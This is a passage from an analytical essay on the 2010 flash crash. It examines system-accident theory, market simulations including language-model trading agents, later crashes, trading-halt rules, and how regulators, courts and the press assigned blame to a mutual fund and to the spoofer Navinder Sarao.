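STAMP reveals more when applied to the selling program, which Vecellio did not analyse separately. The program set its own speed without feedback from the price, and adding that feedback would not have required anyone to understand the rest of the market. Perrow's theory makes it easy to overlook such a simple remedy.

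*From latent risk to market collapse* (Haynes, 2026) applies the Swiss cheese model, which comes from aviation and safety engineering, to trading markets. The model represents each defence as a slice of cheese with holes in it, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Haynes's slices are circuit breakers, controls inside the algorithms, liquidity monitoring, regulatory oversight, and human intervention.

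The Swiss cheese model is useful for listing the safeguards that were missing or did not act on 6 May. The fund's program had no cap on its speed, and no person took part in running it. The circuit breakers that could have halted shares and futures together never tripped, and individual shares had no circuit breaker that applied on every exchange. But the model treats a failed safeguard as a hole that lets trouble through, and the integrity pauses made things worse by taking bids away. Haynes also draws on Perrow's theory, which allows for such interactions, although the image of separate slices tends to make them easy to miss.

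### Objections to the label

People can apply Perrow's theory to almost any disaster once it has happened. The review *Normal Accidents* (MIT Technology Review, 2000) describes Bhopal, Chernobyl, Challenger and the Exxon Valdez as perfect confirmations of his warnings, though Perrow says that none of them was a system accident. Cliff and Northrop make the same mistake about Challenger. People can also argue that a system accident was really a component failure. *Perrow's 'System Accidents'*, an essay on aviation, points out that an interface between two parts can itself count as a part, in which case an unexpected interaction would be a failure of that part.

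Perrow's theory does rule some accidents out, but he often decides which ones by judging how badly people behaved, and he was more forgiving about Three Mile Island than about later disasters. A fairer test would measure complexity and coupling in advance and then see which systems have more accidents. Perrow cites a study of petrochemical plants by Wolf and Berniker that measured both and supported his theory. He also complains that investigators rarely look at plants where the same conditions existed and no accident followed. An explanation of 6 May needs the same comparison with ordinary days. For the E-mini, that comparison suggests that the state of the order book made the difference, since the fast traders followed similar rules on other days.

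A market also has no designer and no shared goal, unlike the plants that Perrow mostly studied. Bloomfield and Wetherilt emphasise this contrast. Each nuclear reactor has a single licensed operator, and engineers understand it well enough to define its dangerous states. In a market, observers can see only part of the state, and trading strategies change far faster than a reactor's design.

The market's lack of a single designer does not seriously weaken the case for calling the crash a system accident. Perrow applies his theory to banking and financial systems, and to shipping, where the vessels in a collision often have different owners. He also argues that a whole field of organisations can have a system accident. If anything, divided ownership makes unexpected interactions more likely, because no one is responsible for looking for them.

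Because traders share no goal, it is unclear what counts as an accident in a market. A falling price harms some traders and benefits others, and a fall of 5 percent may just mean that investors have changed their minds. Vecellio argues that the crash was an accident because prices had stopped reflecting the value of the companies. This is clearly true of Accenture at one cent. It is less obvious for the E-mini at 1,056, although its quick recovery without any news suggests that this price was wrong too.

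Perhaps the most damaging objection to calling the crash a system accident is that a program told to sell $4.1 billion of futures without regard to price is badly designed. If a large, impatient seller pushes the price down, the sequence is linear and anyone could have expected it. Part of the crash did happen this way. Chris Clearfield and James Owen Weatherall, writing in Nautilus in 2015, dismissed the search for a single cause as "the wrong question". They compared the market to a sandpile, where any grain can start an avalanche once the pile is steep enough. They described the fund's order as basically unremarkable, but an order that large deserves some attention.

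Even so, the design fault explains neither the firms' shutdowns over late data nor the stub quotes in shares the fund was not selling. Under Perrow's theory, design faults can be among the failures that interact, so a careless program does not disqualify the crash. The share markets fit his definition well, with several real failures, great confusion and safeguards that did harm. The fall in the E-mini is a borderline case, because one poorly designed order caused so much of it and so few other parts failed.

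Prices also crashed and recovered quickly long before computers did the trading. On 28 May 1962 the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 5.7 percent, and it regained most of that the next day. Cliff and Northrop mention the crashes of 1929 and 1987 and consider speed the main difference in 2010. These precedents count against blaming automation alone, but they are consistent with Perrow's theory, which does not require computers, because people who sell when others sell can also form a feedback loop. In 1962 investors had a night to think before prices recovered. In 2010 the E-mini fell almost as far in under five minutes, and many of the programs that might have bought had already shut down automatically.

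## What simulations and later crashes show

If sensible trading rules can together cause a crash, a simulated market that contains only such rules should sometimes crash. Real markets should also keep having crashes that misconduct doesn't explain, and loosening the links between trading programs should make crashes rarer or smaller.

### A simulated market with three traders

Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin simulated a market with one asset and three traders. Traders A and B are fast programs, and M represents everyone else, from pension funds to slower market makers.

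M acts at random. 40% of the time, it buys or sells one contract at the best available price. Otherwise, it adds an order to the order book, usually at or near the best price. A and B follow the same rule. If the price has dropped by at least two price steps over the last two periods, they sell to every buyer at the best bid, then offer one contract at that price and bid for one contract a step lower. When the price rises, they do the reverse.

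Suppose the price has just dropped two steps. A sells to every buyer at the best bid and places its own bid one step lower. If M adds no new bids, B may then sell to A at that lower price and bid one step lower again. A and B can push the price down this way while trading almost entirely with each other, an extreme form of the hot-potato trading of 6 May.

Each run covered about 17 minutes of simulated trading. The researchers counted a crash if the highest and lowest prices within roughly a minute were more than 5 percent apart, so sudden rises counted too. They varied how often M acted and ran each setting 100 times. In a second set of runs, they represented the mutual fund's order by raising the share of sell orders among M's orders from 50 to 54 percent.

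| Share of periods in which M acts | Crashes per 100 runs, balanced orders | Crashes per 100 runs, extra selling |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 | 2 |
| 70% | 11 | 22 |
| 60% | 45 | 54 |
| 50% | 53 | 68 |
| 20% | 72 | 85 |
| 1% | 97 | 99 |

When M is active, its orders keep interrupting the chain between A and B, but with M nearly absent, the first two price moves in the same direction almost always start a chain that ends in a crash. The extra selling raised the crash rate by at most 15 percentage points, while reducing M's share from 80 to 60 percent raised it by 45 points without any extra selling. In this model, the mix of traders mattered more than the fund's order, although the researchers consider their extra selling conservative because real selling on 6 May was more lopsided.

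The crashes emerged from the rules, but the researchers set M's absence by hand. The model therefore assumes the disappearance of buyers, which is the main thing an explanation of 6 May has to account for. A and B also have no position limits, whereas the real fast traders together never held much more than 4,000 contracts. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin call the rules stylised and accept that other models could produce similar crashes.

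### How a crash spreads through shared holdings

*Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk* (Paulin, Calinescu and Wooldridge, 2018) simulates how a crash spreads between assets, which a model with one asset can't show. The simulation has 50 assets, each with its own order book, and 50 funds that buy them partly with borrowed money. When a fund's debt becomes too large relative to its own capital, its bank makes it sell. Those sales lower the price of everything the fund holds, which causes losses for other funds that hold the same assets and can force them to sell too.

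A fund's slack depends on its leverage, here the ratio of debt to capital, and on how far the bank lets that ratio rise. Let L be the leverage at the start, and let T be the bank's tolerance, so that the bank steps in when leverage exceeds T × L. If the fund's holdings lose a fraction x of their value, its debt stays the same but its capital shrinks, and its leverage becomes:

L / (1 − x × (1 + L))

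Setting this equal to T × L gives the loss at which the fund has to start selling:

x = (1 − 1/T) / (1 + L)

A fund with $1 million of its own and $3 million of debt has an L of 3. If T is 1.01, the fund must sell as soon as its holdings lose about 0.25 percent of their value. That threshold rises to 0.73 percent if T is 1.03 and to 2.3 percent if T is 1.10.

The researchers began each run by having one seller crash a single asset, so only the spread of the crash emerged from the model. Small changes in leverage, capital or tolerance moved the market from a state in which hardly any funds went bankrupt to one in which nearly all did. For funds like the one in the example, crashes almost stopped spreading once T was above 1.03, so in this model about half a percentage point of extra slack was enough to contain them.

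In a separate test with one asset, waiting longer between sell orders also made a crash less likely, whatever the permitted order size. This supports the idea that a cap on the mutual fund's selling speed would have reduced the danger on 6 May.

Extra connections had mixed effects. Holding more kinds of assets gave a crash more routes to spread when funds had borrowed heavily. When they had borrowed moderately, holding a few more assets made a collapse more likely, but holding many more made it less likely because each fund divided its forced sales among many order books. The broken link between the E-mini and SPY also had mixed effects.

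The real crash spread differently. On 6 May, the decline probably passed from futures to shares mainly through arbitrage and protective shutdowns. There was no chain of bankrupt funds between the two markets, and all clearing members paid what they owed. The simulated funds also had no spare cash and always sold quickly and in equal proportion across their holdings, which made contagion more likely. Paulin and colleagues took their types of trader from an earlier model based on the account records of 6 May, so the resemblance between their simulated crashes and the real one is not independent evidence about that day.

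### Traders run by language models

Some recent simulations replace simple trading rules with large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) first asked three of these models what they would do with 300 shares after various price changes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna never traded on price changes alone. DeepSeek V4 Flash sold in 89 percent of cases when the price had just fallen 6 percent and the shares were already worth less than their purchase price. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash sometimes bought after a fall and sometimes sold at a loss.

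Wang and Saxena then filled a simulated market with hundreds of agents that followed these measured answers. The asset's underlying value was always $100. Other traders bought when the price was below that value and sold when it was above, and each trade moved the price more when the market was volatile. Several of the shocks Wang and Saxena tested involved only a large seller, without any deception.

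A sale that lowered the price by 2.6 percent in a market without agents led to a fall of at least 5 percent in 94 percent of runs with 300 DeepSeek agents. A larger sale, which the researchers chose to match the size of the 2010 crash, had these effects:

| Agents in the market | Average of the deepest falls |
|---|---|
| None | 9.2% |
| 400 DeepSeek agents, each deciding every 4 minutes | 17.3% |
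| The same, deciding every 2 minutes | 24.6% |
| The same, deciding every minute | 35.9% |
| The same, on different cycles of 1 to 10 minutes | 13.3% |
| The same, every 4 minutes, with each sale split into four | 11.2% |

These results fit the prediction about loose links well. Faster reactions made the crash worse, and spreading out the agents' decisions or orders made it milder. Adding 400 Luna agents did not make the price fall further, so the effect depends on how the agents' model responds to falling prices.

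The depth of the crash also depended on the type of safety rule. When each agent stopped trading after losing 3 percent of a full position, the larger crash was no deeper than without agents. When a stop-loss order instead sold the agent's shares at the same threshold, the price fell by more than half in all 150 runs of the larger crash, even when another rule froze the agents' ordinary orders after a sharp fall.

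The stopping rule worked in the simulation because most of the agents that stopped would otherwise have sold, and the traders who bought below $100 never left. On 6 May 2010, many of the firms that paused would otherwise have been buying, so their withdrawal helped to empty the order books. The simulation therefore leaves out the loss of buyers, which was the worst part of the real crash.

The agents' behaviour is also uncertain, because Wang and Saxena inferred it from nine answers per market situation. When they resampled those answers, the larger crash with 400 DeepSeek agents stayed between 15.8 and 18.1 percent, but with 300 agents the smaller sale led to a crash in anywhere from 40 to 100 percent of runs. They tested one model making live decisions inside the market, but only after a false news report, not after a fall in price alone.

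Other evidence on such agents is mixed. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes a simulation with up to 1,000 agents in which optimistic beliefs spread and produced bubbles. It also describes Federal Reserve experiments in which language-model agents followed the crowd less than human subjects did. None of the studies it reviews applied standard measures of herding to agents trading in live markets.

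In all three simulations, prices fell sharply even though no simulated trader was trying to cause a fall, which shows that a crash can happen without a culprit. The simulations can't establish that this happened on 6 May, because many different sets of rules can produce a similar price chart, and researchers choose rules with the crash already in mind. Researchers need records of who traded and who withdrew to decide between explanations. Such records exist for the E-mini trades but not for the private limits that made firms stop trading.

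### Thousands of sub-second price jumps

The physicist Neil Johnson and colleagues found 18,520 very fast price jumps in US shares between 2006 and 2011, or at least a dozen on an average trading day. They counted a jump when a price moved more than 0.8 percent within 1.5 seconds, with at least ten changes in one direction and none in the other. *The October 2014 United States Treasury bond flash crash*, a study of a later crash, reports that about a dozen jumps a day still occurred years afterwards.

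In *Brave new world*, a review for the UK government, Johnson and Zhao blame crowds of similar programs. A program that has to react within milliseconds can't be very complicated, which limits how much it can differ from its rivals. The people who write these programs also have similar training, move between the same firms and attend the same conferences. Several firms may therefore unknowingly use nearly the same strategy, and when conditions favour it, their programs all trade in the same direction at once.

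Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, offer a rival explanation based on market rules. They examined 5,140 mini flash crashes from four volatile months, September to November 2008 and May 2010. More of these were price rises than falls.

US rules require a trader to take the best displayed price on every exchange before accepting a worse one, but they don't protect the orders behind those prices. An "intermarket sweep order" lets a trader send orders to all the exchanges at once and then trade through the rest of one exchange's book without checking whether the others still have better prices.

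Suppose exchange A has bids for 100 shares each at $40.00, $39.80, $39.60 and $39.40. Exchange B has a bid for 100 shares at $40.00 and another for 1,000 at $39.99. A trader sends a sweep order to sell 400 shares on A and, as the rules require, an order to sell 100 at the best price on B. The price on A falls 1.5 percent, although B still has a bid for 1,000 shares at $39.99.

Golub and colleagues attributed 3,488 jumps, or about 68 percent, to sweep orders. They attributed another 238 to exchanges that sent part of an order elsewhere to match a better price and then filled the rest from their own thin order books. They could not classify the remaining 28 percent. In one example, on 7 October 2008, Goldman Sachs shares fell 1.6 percent in less than 400 milliseconds. The last 57 of the 58 trades carried the sweep-order label.

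The label identifies the type of order but not the trader, so if five programs had reacted to one another with sweep orders, Golub and colleagues would have put the jump in the same category as a single trader's impatient sale. Later work makes the single-trader explanation more likely. In *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018) found that one market order accounted for the largest part of the price change in at least 60 percent of the jumps they studied. They conclude that most jumps are not necessarily the result of feedback among high-frequency traders.

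Other programs may still have contributed by withdrawing. In 38 percent of the jumps that Golub and colleagues studied, the best displayed order disappeared before anyone traded with it. The average gap between the best buying and selling prices across exchanges rose from 0.24 to 0.58 percent of the price and stayed wide for the next minute. In *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025) compared jumps from different years and found that liquidity played the dominant role.

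The thousands of jumps are therefore weaker evidence for the system-accident reading than one might expect from their number, because many probably began with one large order in a thin order book. They do show that prices can jump without news or a known manipulator. Sweep orders, the rival explanation, depend on competing exchanges, so they could have contributed to the disorder in individual shares on 6 May, but not directly to the fall in the E-mini, which trades on a single exchange.

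### A bond-market shock and a day without a crash

On 15 October 2014, bond prices in the US Treasury market, one of the most heavily traded in the world, rose sharply and fell back within minutes. This was a much larger event than a jump in a single share. The official investigators had data on individual participants, but their report "did not reveal a clear, single cause", as quoted in *AI ethics and systemic risks in finance*. The investigators identified the close interdependence between human and automated traders as something to watch.

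The Treasury event supports the prediction that large price shocks can happen without an obvious cause. In one respect it is a better example than 6 May, because investigators did not attribute it mainly to one unusually large order. But their failure to find a single cause does not show that an interaction among strategies caused the event, because an important cause could have left no trace in their records.

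Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin compared 6 May 2010 with 9 August 2011, the busiest day for order messages at Chicago's exchange up to the time of their study. Both days brought worrying news, and their trading rates and price swings were similar before the hour of the crash. On the later day, however, trading stayed orderly, and arbitrage kept the prices of the E-mini and SPY in line with each other.

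Heavy, fast, automated trading on bad news is therefore not enough to cause a crash. Sell orders came to outnumber buy orders far more on the afternoon of 6 May than on 9 August, but a single comparison can't show whether that difference mattered most, particularly since regulators had introduced new safeguards in the meantime.

### Trading pauses and the morning of 24 August 2015

The new safeguards included circuit breakers for single shares. In June 2010, the SEC approved a trial rule that paused trading in a share for five minutes if its price had moved sharply in the previous five minutes. On 31 May 2012, it approved a replacement called Limit Up-Limit Down.

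For shares of large companies, the newer rule generally prevents trades more than 5 percent above or below the average price of the previous five minutes. If that average is $40, nobody can trade below $38 or above $42. If the price stays at one of these limits for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes. Under this rule, Accenture's share price could not have fallen from about $40 to a cent in a couple of minutes.

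In Wang and Saxena's simulation, the rule reduced the larger crash with 400 DeepSeek agents from 17.3 to 12.9 percent. It did not reduce the smaller crash, probably because the average fell with the price and lowered the limits. A price band is therefore much better at stopping absurd trades than at stopping a steady fall.

On 24 August 2015, fears about China's economy set off a worldwide sell-off, and US trading opened in disorder. The SEC's preliminary study counted 1,278 trading halts, according to The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility*. More than 80 percent of them were in exchange-traded products, mostly funds of the kind that had suffered so badly in 2010, the SEC's chief economist said in remarks reported in InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24*. The halts affected 327 such products, so each of these had more than three on average.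 (The Trade places all 1,278 halts in the 327 products, and InvestmentNews describes 1,278 halted securities. The figures fit together best if 1,278 is the total number of halts.)

The study found that the rules for opening the market and halting trades had added to the volatility. Pauses can do this because a fund's price depends on the prices of the shares it holds. A market maker who buys a fund normally limits the risk by selling those shares. If trading in some of them is paused, the market maker can't tell exactly what the fund is worth or fully hedge the purchase, and will bid less or not at all. The fund's price may then fall to its own limit and trigger another pause.

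The rule also had a clear flaw in how it set each day's first reference price. If a security had no trade in its opening auction, the system used the midpoint between the opening bid and offer. Suppose a fund is worth $50, but the only opening bid is $40 and the lowest offer is $50. The midpoint is $45, and a 5 percent band around it ends at $47.25. The fund then can't trade at its true value, and a price rising back toward $50 hits the upper limit and causes a pause.

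According to the SEC, the exchanges' analysis showed that this method often produced a skewed reference price, and that most halts occurred in securities with no opening-auction trade. The exchanges changed the method on 18 July 2016. Some in the industry wanted to go further. One market participant told InvestmentNews that fewer halts would let supply and demand work better. In his firm's survey, fund providers, market makers and exchange officials agreed that the rules should change, but not on how.

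The faulty reference price was a calibration error that exchange staff could identify and correct without understanding every program in the market, which counts against Perrow's pessimism about safety devices. But calibration does not explain everything, because the designers of the bands were protecting shares one at a time. A pause that is sensible for one share can remove a price that hundreds of funds depend on, which fits Perrow's warning that a safety device adds new ways for parts to interact.

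A better reference price would have prevented many of the unnecessary pauses, but even perfectly set bands would pause some shares and not others during a real sell-off. A stronger test of Perrow's claim is whether pauses still spread from shares to funds on a very volatile morning under the corrected rule. The events of 24 August don't provide that test, because the bad reference prices and the broken hedges occurred together.

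## How the named culprit changed

Researchers have mostly studied 6 May as a set of interactions, but news coverage usually focused on one culprit at a time. Suspicion fell first on a careless typist, then on a mutual fund and, five years later, on Sarao. High-frequency traders were under suspicion throughout. The official documents were nearly always more cautiously worded than the headlines about them.

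### Guesses and suspects in May 2010

Journalists began to speculate about the cause before the market had closed. Between 3:22 and 4:00 p.m., writers on a Wall Street Journal blog asked whether it was computerised trading, a technical glitch or a "fat-finger trade", meaning a mistyped order (Borch, 2016, *High-frequency Trading, Algorithmic Finance, and the Flash Crash*).

A Journal writer called the crash the "Flash Crash" in a headline at 4:15, and less than an hour later the blog reported that the name was catching on. The name echoed "flash trading", a controversial practice in electronic markets. In Borch's view, it reflected the speed of the fall and an immediate suspicion of high-frequency traders, though nobody had evidence against them yet.

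Regulators were under pressure to explain the crash. On 11 May, Chilton (2010) wrote in *Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding the Market Events of May 6th* that "We don't know" was "simply not acceptable". The same day, the CFTC's chairman, Gary Gensler, told a House subcommittee about a trader that had sold E-minis and bought none between 2:32 and 2:51, without naming the firm. He said the trader didn't appear to have been trying to push prices down, since it had kept selling as they recovered.

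Three days later, Reuters identified the seller as Waddell & Reed, using an internal document from the exchange's owner. *Last week's flash crash catalyzed by one firm?* (Barr, 2010) reported that Reuters had "fingered" the company, but that regulators did not find its sales suspicious. Waddell & Reed's shares fell 5 percent that day. The subheading of Gulf News' *Waddell & Reed is mystery trader in market plunge* stated that the firm sold all 75,000 contracts in six minutes, but the article stated that it took 20 minutes.

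Rooney (2010), in *Waddell & Reed responds to 'flash crash' reports*, reports that Waddell & Reed called itself a "bona fide hedger" and possibly one of 250 investors trading the E-mini that day. The 250 seems to be a garbled version of a count by CFTC and SEC staff, who found that about 250 firms processed E-mini trades between 2:00 and 3:00 p.m. on behalf of thousands of accounts.

In their preliminary report of 18 May, the staff wrote that they had found "no evidence" of a fat-finger error, though they could not completely rule one out. They accused no particular trader in their six working hypotheses, which concerned matters such as stub quotes, stop-loss orders and the links between futures and shares. They described the large seller but did not name it, explaining in a footnote that the law generally forbids disclosing more about such traders. The omission therefore doesn't mean that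 they were unsure which firm it was.

Two days later, senators turned their attention to fast traders at the Senate Banking Committee hearing *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge* (2010). Mark Warner raised the growth of high-frequency trading as a possible cause. Jim Bunning was troubled that some fast traders who claimed to be market makers had withdrawn. But he also thought the markets had apparently worked as they were supposed to under the existing rules, a description closer to a system accident than to a crime.

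Gensler told the senators that the seller's volume limit might have spread the order over several hours on other days, but may have been ineffective when volume was ten times higher. He described the program's main weakness four months before the final report, but did not claim that it caused the crash.

### The mutual fund takes the blame

In the final report, which the agencies released at the end of September, the staff traced the plunge to a sale by a "large fundamental trader", whom they again did not name. They also wrote, in a passage that Borch quotes, that high-frequency traders bought some of the contracts and then "aggressively sold" them. Schapiro and Gensler (2010) announced in *Statement by SEC Chairman Schapiro and CFTC Chairman Gensler on the Joint Report* that the report "identifies what happened". Chilton concluded from the same report that there was no single culprit.

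Many headlines focused on the sale. CNNMoney wrote that a trading program had "sparked" the crash. The Economist's *What caused the flash crash* blamed "one big, bad trade", although the article called the sale the main trigger and also described a nervous market with little liquidity. The trade publication WatersTechnology went furthest. Its *SEC-CFTC Find Flash-Crash Smoking Gun* called the selling program "the face of evil behind the crash" and wrongly said it had a 20-minute deadline.

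For a while this took the blame off the fast traders. Daly, in *The Telltale Trade*, called the finding the "complete opposite" of what most people had believed. In WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the analyst Paul Zubulake said that high-frequency traders "were not responsible" and that there had been "no market manipulation". His first claim goes further than the staff's description supports, because the staff had described the fast traders' selling as part of the fall. Prosecutors contradicted his second claim in 2015.

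Eric Hunsader of Nanex, which disputed the case against the fund, blamed a single trader instead. He told Euromoney's *Securities trading* that this trader had bought 3,000 of the fund's contracts, had resold them all within 50 milliseconds, and "may have been trying to make an impact". Market data cannot show what a seller intended.

### Why fast traders stayed under suspicion

Suspicion of high-frequency traders continued after the final report. In 2014 the journalist Michael Lewis published *Flash Boys*, a bestseller about a trader who believed that fast firms were exploiting slower investors. In the book, investors who had ignored the trader's warnings call him after the flash crash. Lewis wrote that the market had fallen "for no obvious reason" and compared the day with the crash of October 1929.

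Borch uses the word "eventalization" for the way people turn a stretch of trading into a distinct event with a beginning, an end and leading actors. People draw these boundaries differently. Didier Sornette and Susanne von der Becke's paper on the dangers of high-frequency trading describes the drop but leaves out the recovery. A New York high-frequency trader whom Borch interviewed stressed what he called the "Flash Recovery" and thought trading programs deserved much of the credit for it.

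These boundaries also affect who looks guilty. The obvious suspects for the fall of the E-mini are people who sold E-minis or placed sell orders they meant to cancel, but no single trader in the Chicago futures market is an adequate suspect if the event includes the disorder in individual shares.

Borch argues that the crash attracted more attention than its known effects justified. The SEC's chairman, Mary Schapiro, estimated that falling prices had triggered more than $2 billion of private investors' stop-loss orders. If those orders had been filled at 10 percent below the day's closing prices, the investors would have lost over $200 million. That loss is small compared with those in the crash of October 1987, when the US market fell about 23 percent and stayed down for months. Most of the 380 financial advisers surveyed by the asset manager BlackRock reported little effect.

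Borch attributes the lasting interest to two older fears, of technology running out of control and of crowds that sweep individuals along. In accounts of the flash crash, trading programs take the place of the crowd. This is a plausible reading of what journalists and academics wrote, but it does not establish why their readers cared. Borch may also understate the harm, because an average reveals little about private investors whose losing trades the exchanges refused to cancel. Most of the roughly 30 market participants he interviewed worked in automated trading and had reasons to be relaxed about it.

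Fear of machines explains the focus on fast traders better than it explains the later focus on Sarao. Borch notes that some commentators doubted the charges because they thought markets had become too complex and interconnected for one person to bring down.

### The case against Sarao

The criminal and civil cases began in secret and took almost five years:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 11 February 2015 | An FBI agent swears the criminal complaint, under seal |
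| 17 April 2015 | The CFTC files its civil complaint, also under seal, and a judge freezes Sarao's assets |
| 21 April 2015 | British police arrest Sarao, and both complaints become public |
| 9 November 2016 | Sarao pleads guilty to two criminal counts in Chicago |
| 17 November 2016 | The CFTC announces the civil settlement |
| 28 January 2020 | A judge sentences him to time served and a year of home detention |

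When the case became public, the CFTC (2015) alleged that Sarao's conduct had "contributed to" an extreme order-book imbalance, which in turn "contributed to market conditions that led to the Flash Crash". The agency thus placed two steps between his orders and the crash, and alleged only a contribution to each. LaBerta, the FBI agent, listed ten days on which Sarao had allegedly manipulated the market, including 6 May.

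Other accounts linked Sarao to the crash more directly. The headline of Fortune's *U.K. trader charged with role in sparking the 2010 ‘flash crash’* (2015) included no intermediate step, and the article attributed the claim that he had helped to "spark" the crash to the Justice Department. Hagens Berman, the whistleblower's law firm, wrote that according to the CFTC he was "a significant factor", a stronger phrase than any in the agency's own announcement. Within a year, Fortune (2016) reported on the study by Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, according to which Sarao "probably didn't, and couldn't" have caused the crash.

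### What Sarao admitted

Sarao fought extradition for about a year, through several appeals, according to the National Law Review's *US Attorney, CFTC, and Navinder Sarao*. He was indicted on 22 counts and pleaded guilty to two, one of wire fraud and one of spoofing, under the terms in the Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2016).

The spoofing count concerned orders placed on 10 March 2014, not the flash crash. That day, Sarao placed five orders to sell 300 E-mini contracts each, worth about $140 million in total, and cancelled them all within an hour and a half.

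The wire-fraud count covered a scheme that ran from 2009 to 2014. The agreement's statement of facts lists 6 May 2010 as one of ten example days but does not mention the crash. Sarao admitted turning on his layering program about 14 times that day and placing about 85 orders with it. He also agreed to give up $12.9 million, which was his profit from spoofing over the whole period, not an estimate of the damage on 6 May.

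Some news reports treated Sarao's guilty plea as a confession to causing the crash. Engadget's *Trader pleads guilty to sparking stock market 'Flash Crash'* (2016) named a nonexistent offence in its headline and called the crash "manufactured". According to DW's *'Flash crash' trader pleads guilty in US* (2016), Sarao "had wiped out nearly $1 trillion" of share value. The Reuters story in Fortune's *‘Flash Crash’ Trader Pleads Guilty to Fraud* (2016) was more careful, reporting that he pleaded guilty to charges that he "contributed to" the crash. Even that wording obscures the fact that he would have been guilty of both offences even if the market had stayed calm that afternoon.

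In the civil settlement, Sarao came closer to admitting a role in the crash. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), he admitted every allegation in the agency's complaint, not only the order-book imbalance and the artificial prices. He therefore accepted that his orders contributed to the "market conditions" before the crash, though no one tested that claim at a trial.

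The settlement required him to pay back the $12.9 million and pay a penalty of twice that amount. It also banned him from trading for life.

### The sentence and what the courts decided

By 2020 the Justice Department was asking the judge not to send Sarao back to prison. It cited his confession, his diagnosis of Asperger's syndrome and his help in understanding and prosecuting other spoofing. His lawyers at Dechert (2020) reported that he would serve no time beyond the four months he had spent in a British prison in 2015. A probation officer warned that US authorities might be unable to enforce a year of home detention in Britain.

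The judge, Virginia Kendall, said that the case had at first seemed to involve a criminal mastermind, but that Sarao turned out to live with his parents, in a bedroom that had stuffed animals and looked unchanged since he was 13. She told him that his actions had "contributed to abusing the integrity of the market", but she did not blame him for the crash in the remarks quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing*. The article's first sentence reported that his trades "may have contributed" to the sell-off, but further down it reported that authorities had said they "helped start" it.

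No court decided that Sarao caused the flash crash. The criminal court didn't need to, and the civil court approved findings that both sides had agreed on. Purdy came closest to addressing the question when he said in his extradition ruling that Sarao was not wholly or mostly to blame.

### Whether the new account replaced the old one

Sarao does not appear in the 2010 report, even as an unnamed trader. When his arrest became public, Bloomberg reported that it had "upended" the regulators' analysis, as quoted in HuffPost's *Lessons From the "Flash Crash" Regulatory Fiasco*.

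The case against Sarao added a possible reason for the order-book imbalance to the earlier explanation of the crash. The fund's sale, the fast traders' resales and the firms' shutdowns all happened regardless of what Sarao was doing, and the CFTC did not withdraw its account of them when it charged him. The court order in the civil case also relies on the staff's preliminary findings to link the imbalance to the crash.

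The two accounts are still hard to reconcile. In 2010 the staff presented the fund's sale as the trigger, while the CFTC's 2015 account barely relied on the fund. When announcing the case, neither agency explained how much of the crash to attribute to the fund and how much to the defendant.

The charges also exposed a possible weakness in the first inquiry. For their preliminary report, CFTC staff looked most closely at the ten accounts with the largest long positions and the ten with the largest short ones. That method is good for finding a fund selling 75,000 contracts, but poor for finding someone whose influence came from orders that almost never traded.

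### Documented reasons for the change

The best-documented reason for the shift to Sarao is a whistleblower's tip. The whistleblower's lawyers at Hagens Berman wrote that he spent hundreds of hours studying data before taking his analysis to the CFTC, and that his analysis prompted both cases. They had an interest in stressing their client's role, but the news report preserved in News Sniffer's *Trader Arrested in Manipulation That Contributed to 2010 ‘Flash Crash’* also says that the government found Sarao after the whistleblower came forward. Consultants for the prosecution then examined almost 400 days of Sarao's trading and found the layering technique on about 63 percent of those days.

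According to LaBerta, exchanges in the United States and Europe had already noticed Sarao placing and quickly cancelling large orders several times in 2009 and 2010. The Chicago exchange contacted him in March 2009 about orders he had placed and cancelled before the market opened. It followed up with a letter reminding him that such orders had to be genuine. By coincidence, the letter was dated 6 May 2010. Later that month he told his broker that he had called the exchange and "told em to kiss my ass".

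The letter shows that a lack of information about Sarao cannot fully explain why his name took five years to emerge. But it concerned earlier orders, so it doesn't establish that the exchange had connected him with the crash. The whistleblower apparently added an analysis that tied his orders to the day of the crash.

The change from explaining the crash to prosecuting someone also mattered. The 2010 report could describe a badly designed selling program or a shortage of bids without accusing anyone of a crime, but an enforcement case needs a defendant and a broken rule. Regulators never accused the fund of breaking a rule with its sale, and passing contracts quickly between traders is not in itself illegal. A spoofer was therefore a much likelier defendant than the fund or the traders passing contracts, even if he had contributed little to the fall. Nobody involved has given this as the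 reason for charging Sarao, but it follows from what prosecutors can charge.

### Conjectures about motive

HuffPost's article suggests a less flattering motive, that regulators preferred to blame a trader because they oversee the market's structure and would be partly responsible if it makes small falls snowball. The article offers no direct evidence of this, and some of the record counts against it. Weeks before the final report, Schapiro called the crash a clear "market failure" in a speech that Borch cites, and did not treat it as a freak event. Her agency had begun to change the trading rules by then.

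News Sniffer's report mentions another possible influence, the pressure on authorities to find wrongdoing in the markets after *Flash Boys* came out in 2014. The first charges followed within a year. But the timing alone doesn't show how much the book contributed, because the whistleblower's evidence would have given prosecutors a case anyway.

The appeal of a single villain is harder to test. It would explain why so many headlines blamed the whole crash on the fund, and later on Sarao, when the articles or official papers behind them mentioned other causes. It would also explain why Hunsader looked for another lone trader after dismissing the fund. But headlines are short, and "contributed to an imbalance that contributed to market conditions" would be hard to fit into one even if nobody wanted a villain.

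## How to divide causation and responsibility

Most official accounts of the 6 May crash said only that particular factors "contributed", a word that covers both decisive and trivial effects. Lawyers, computer scientists and economists have developed more exact ways to divide an outcome among its contributors. These methods can give very different answers for the same crash, and none of them determines who deserves blame.

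### Four tests of causation

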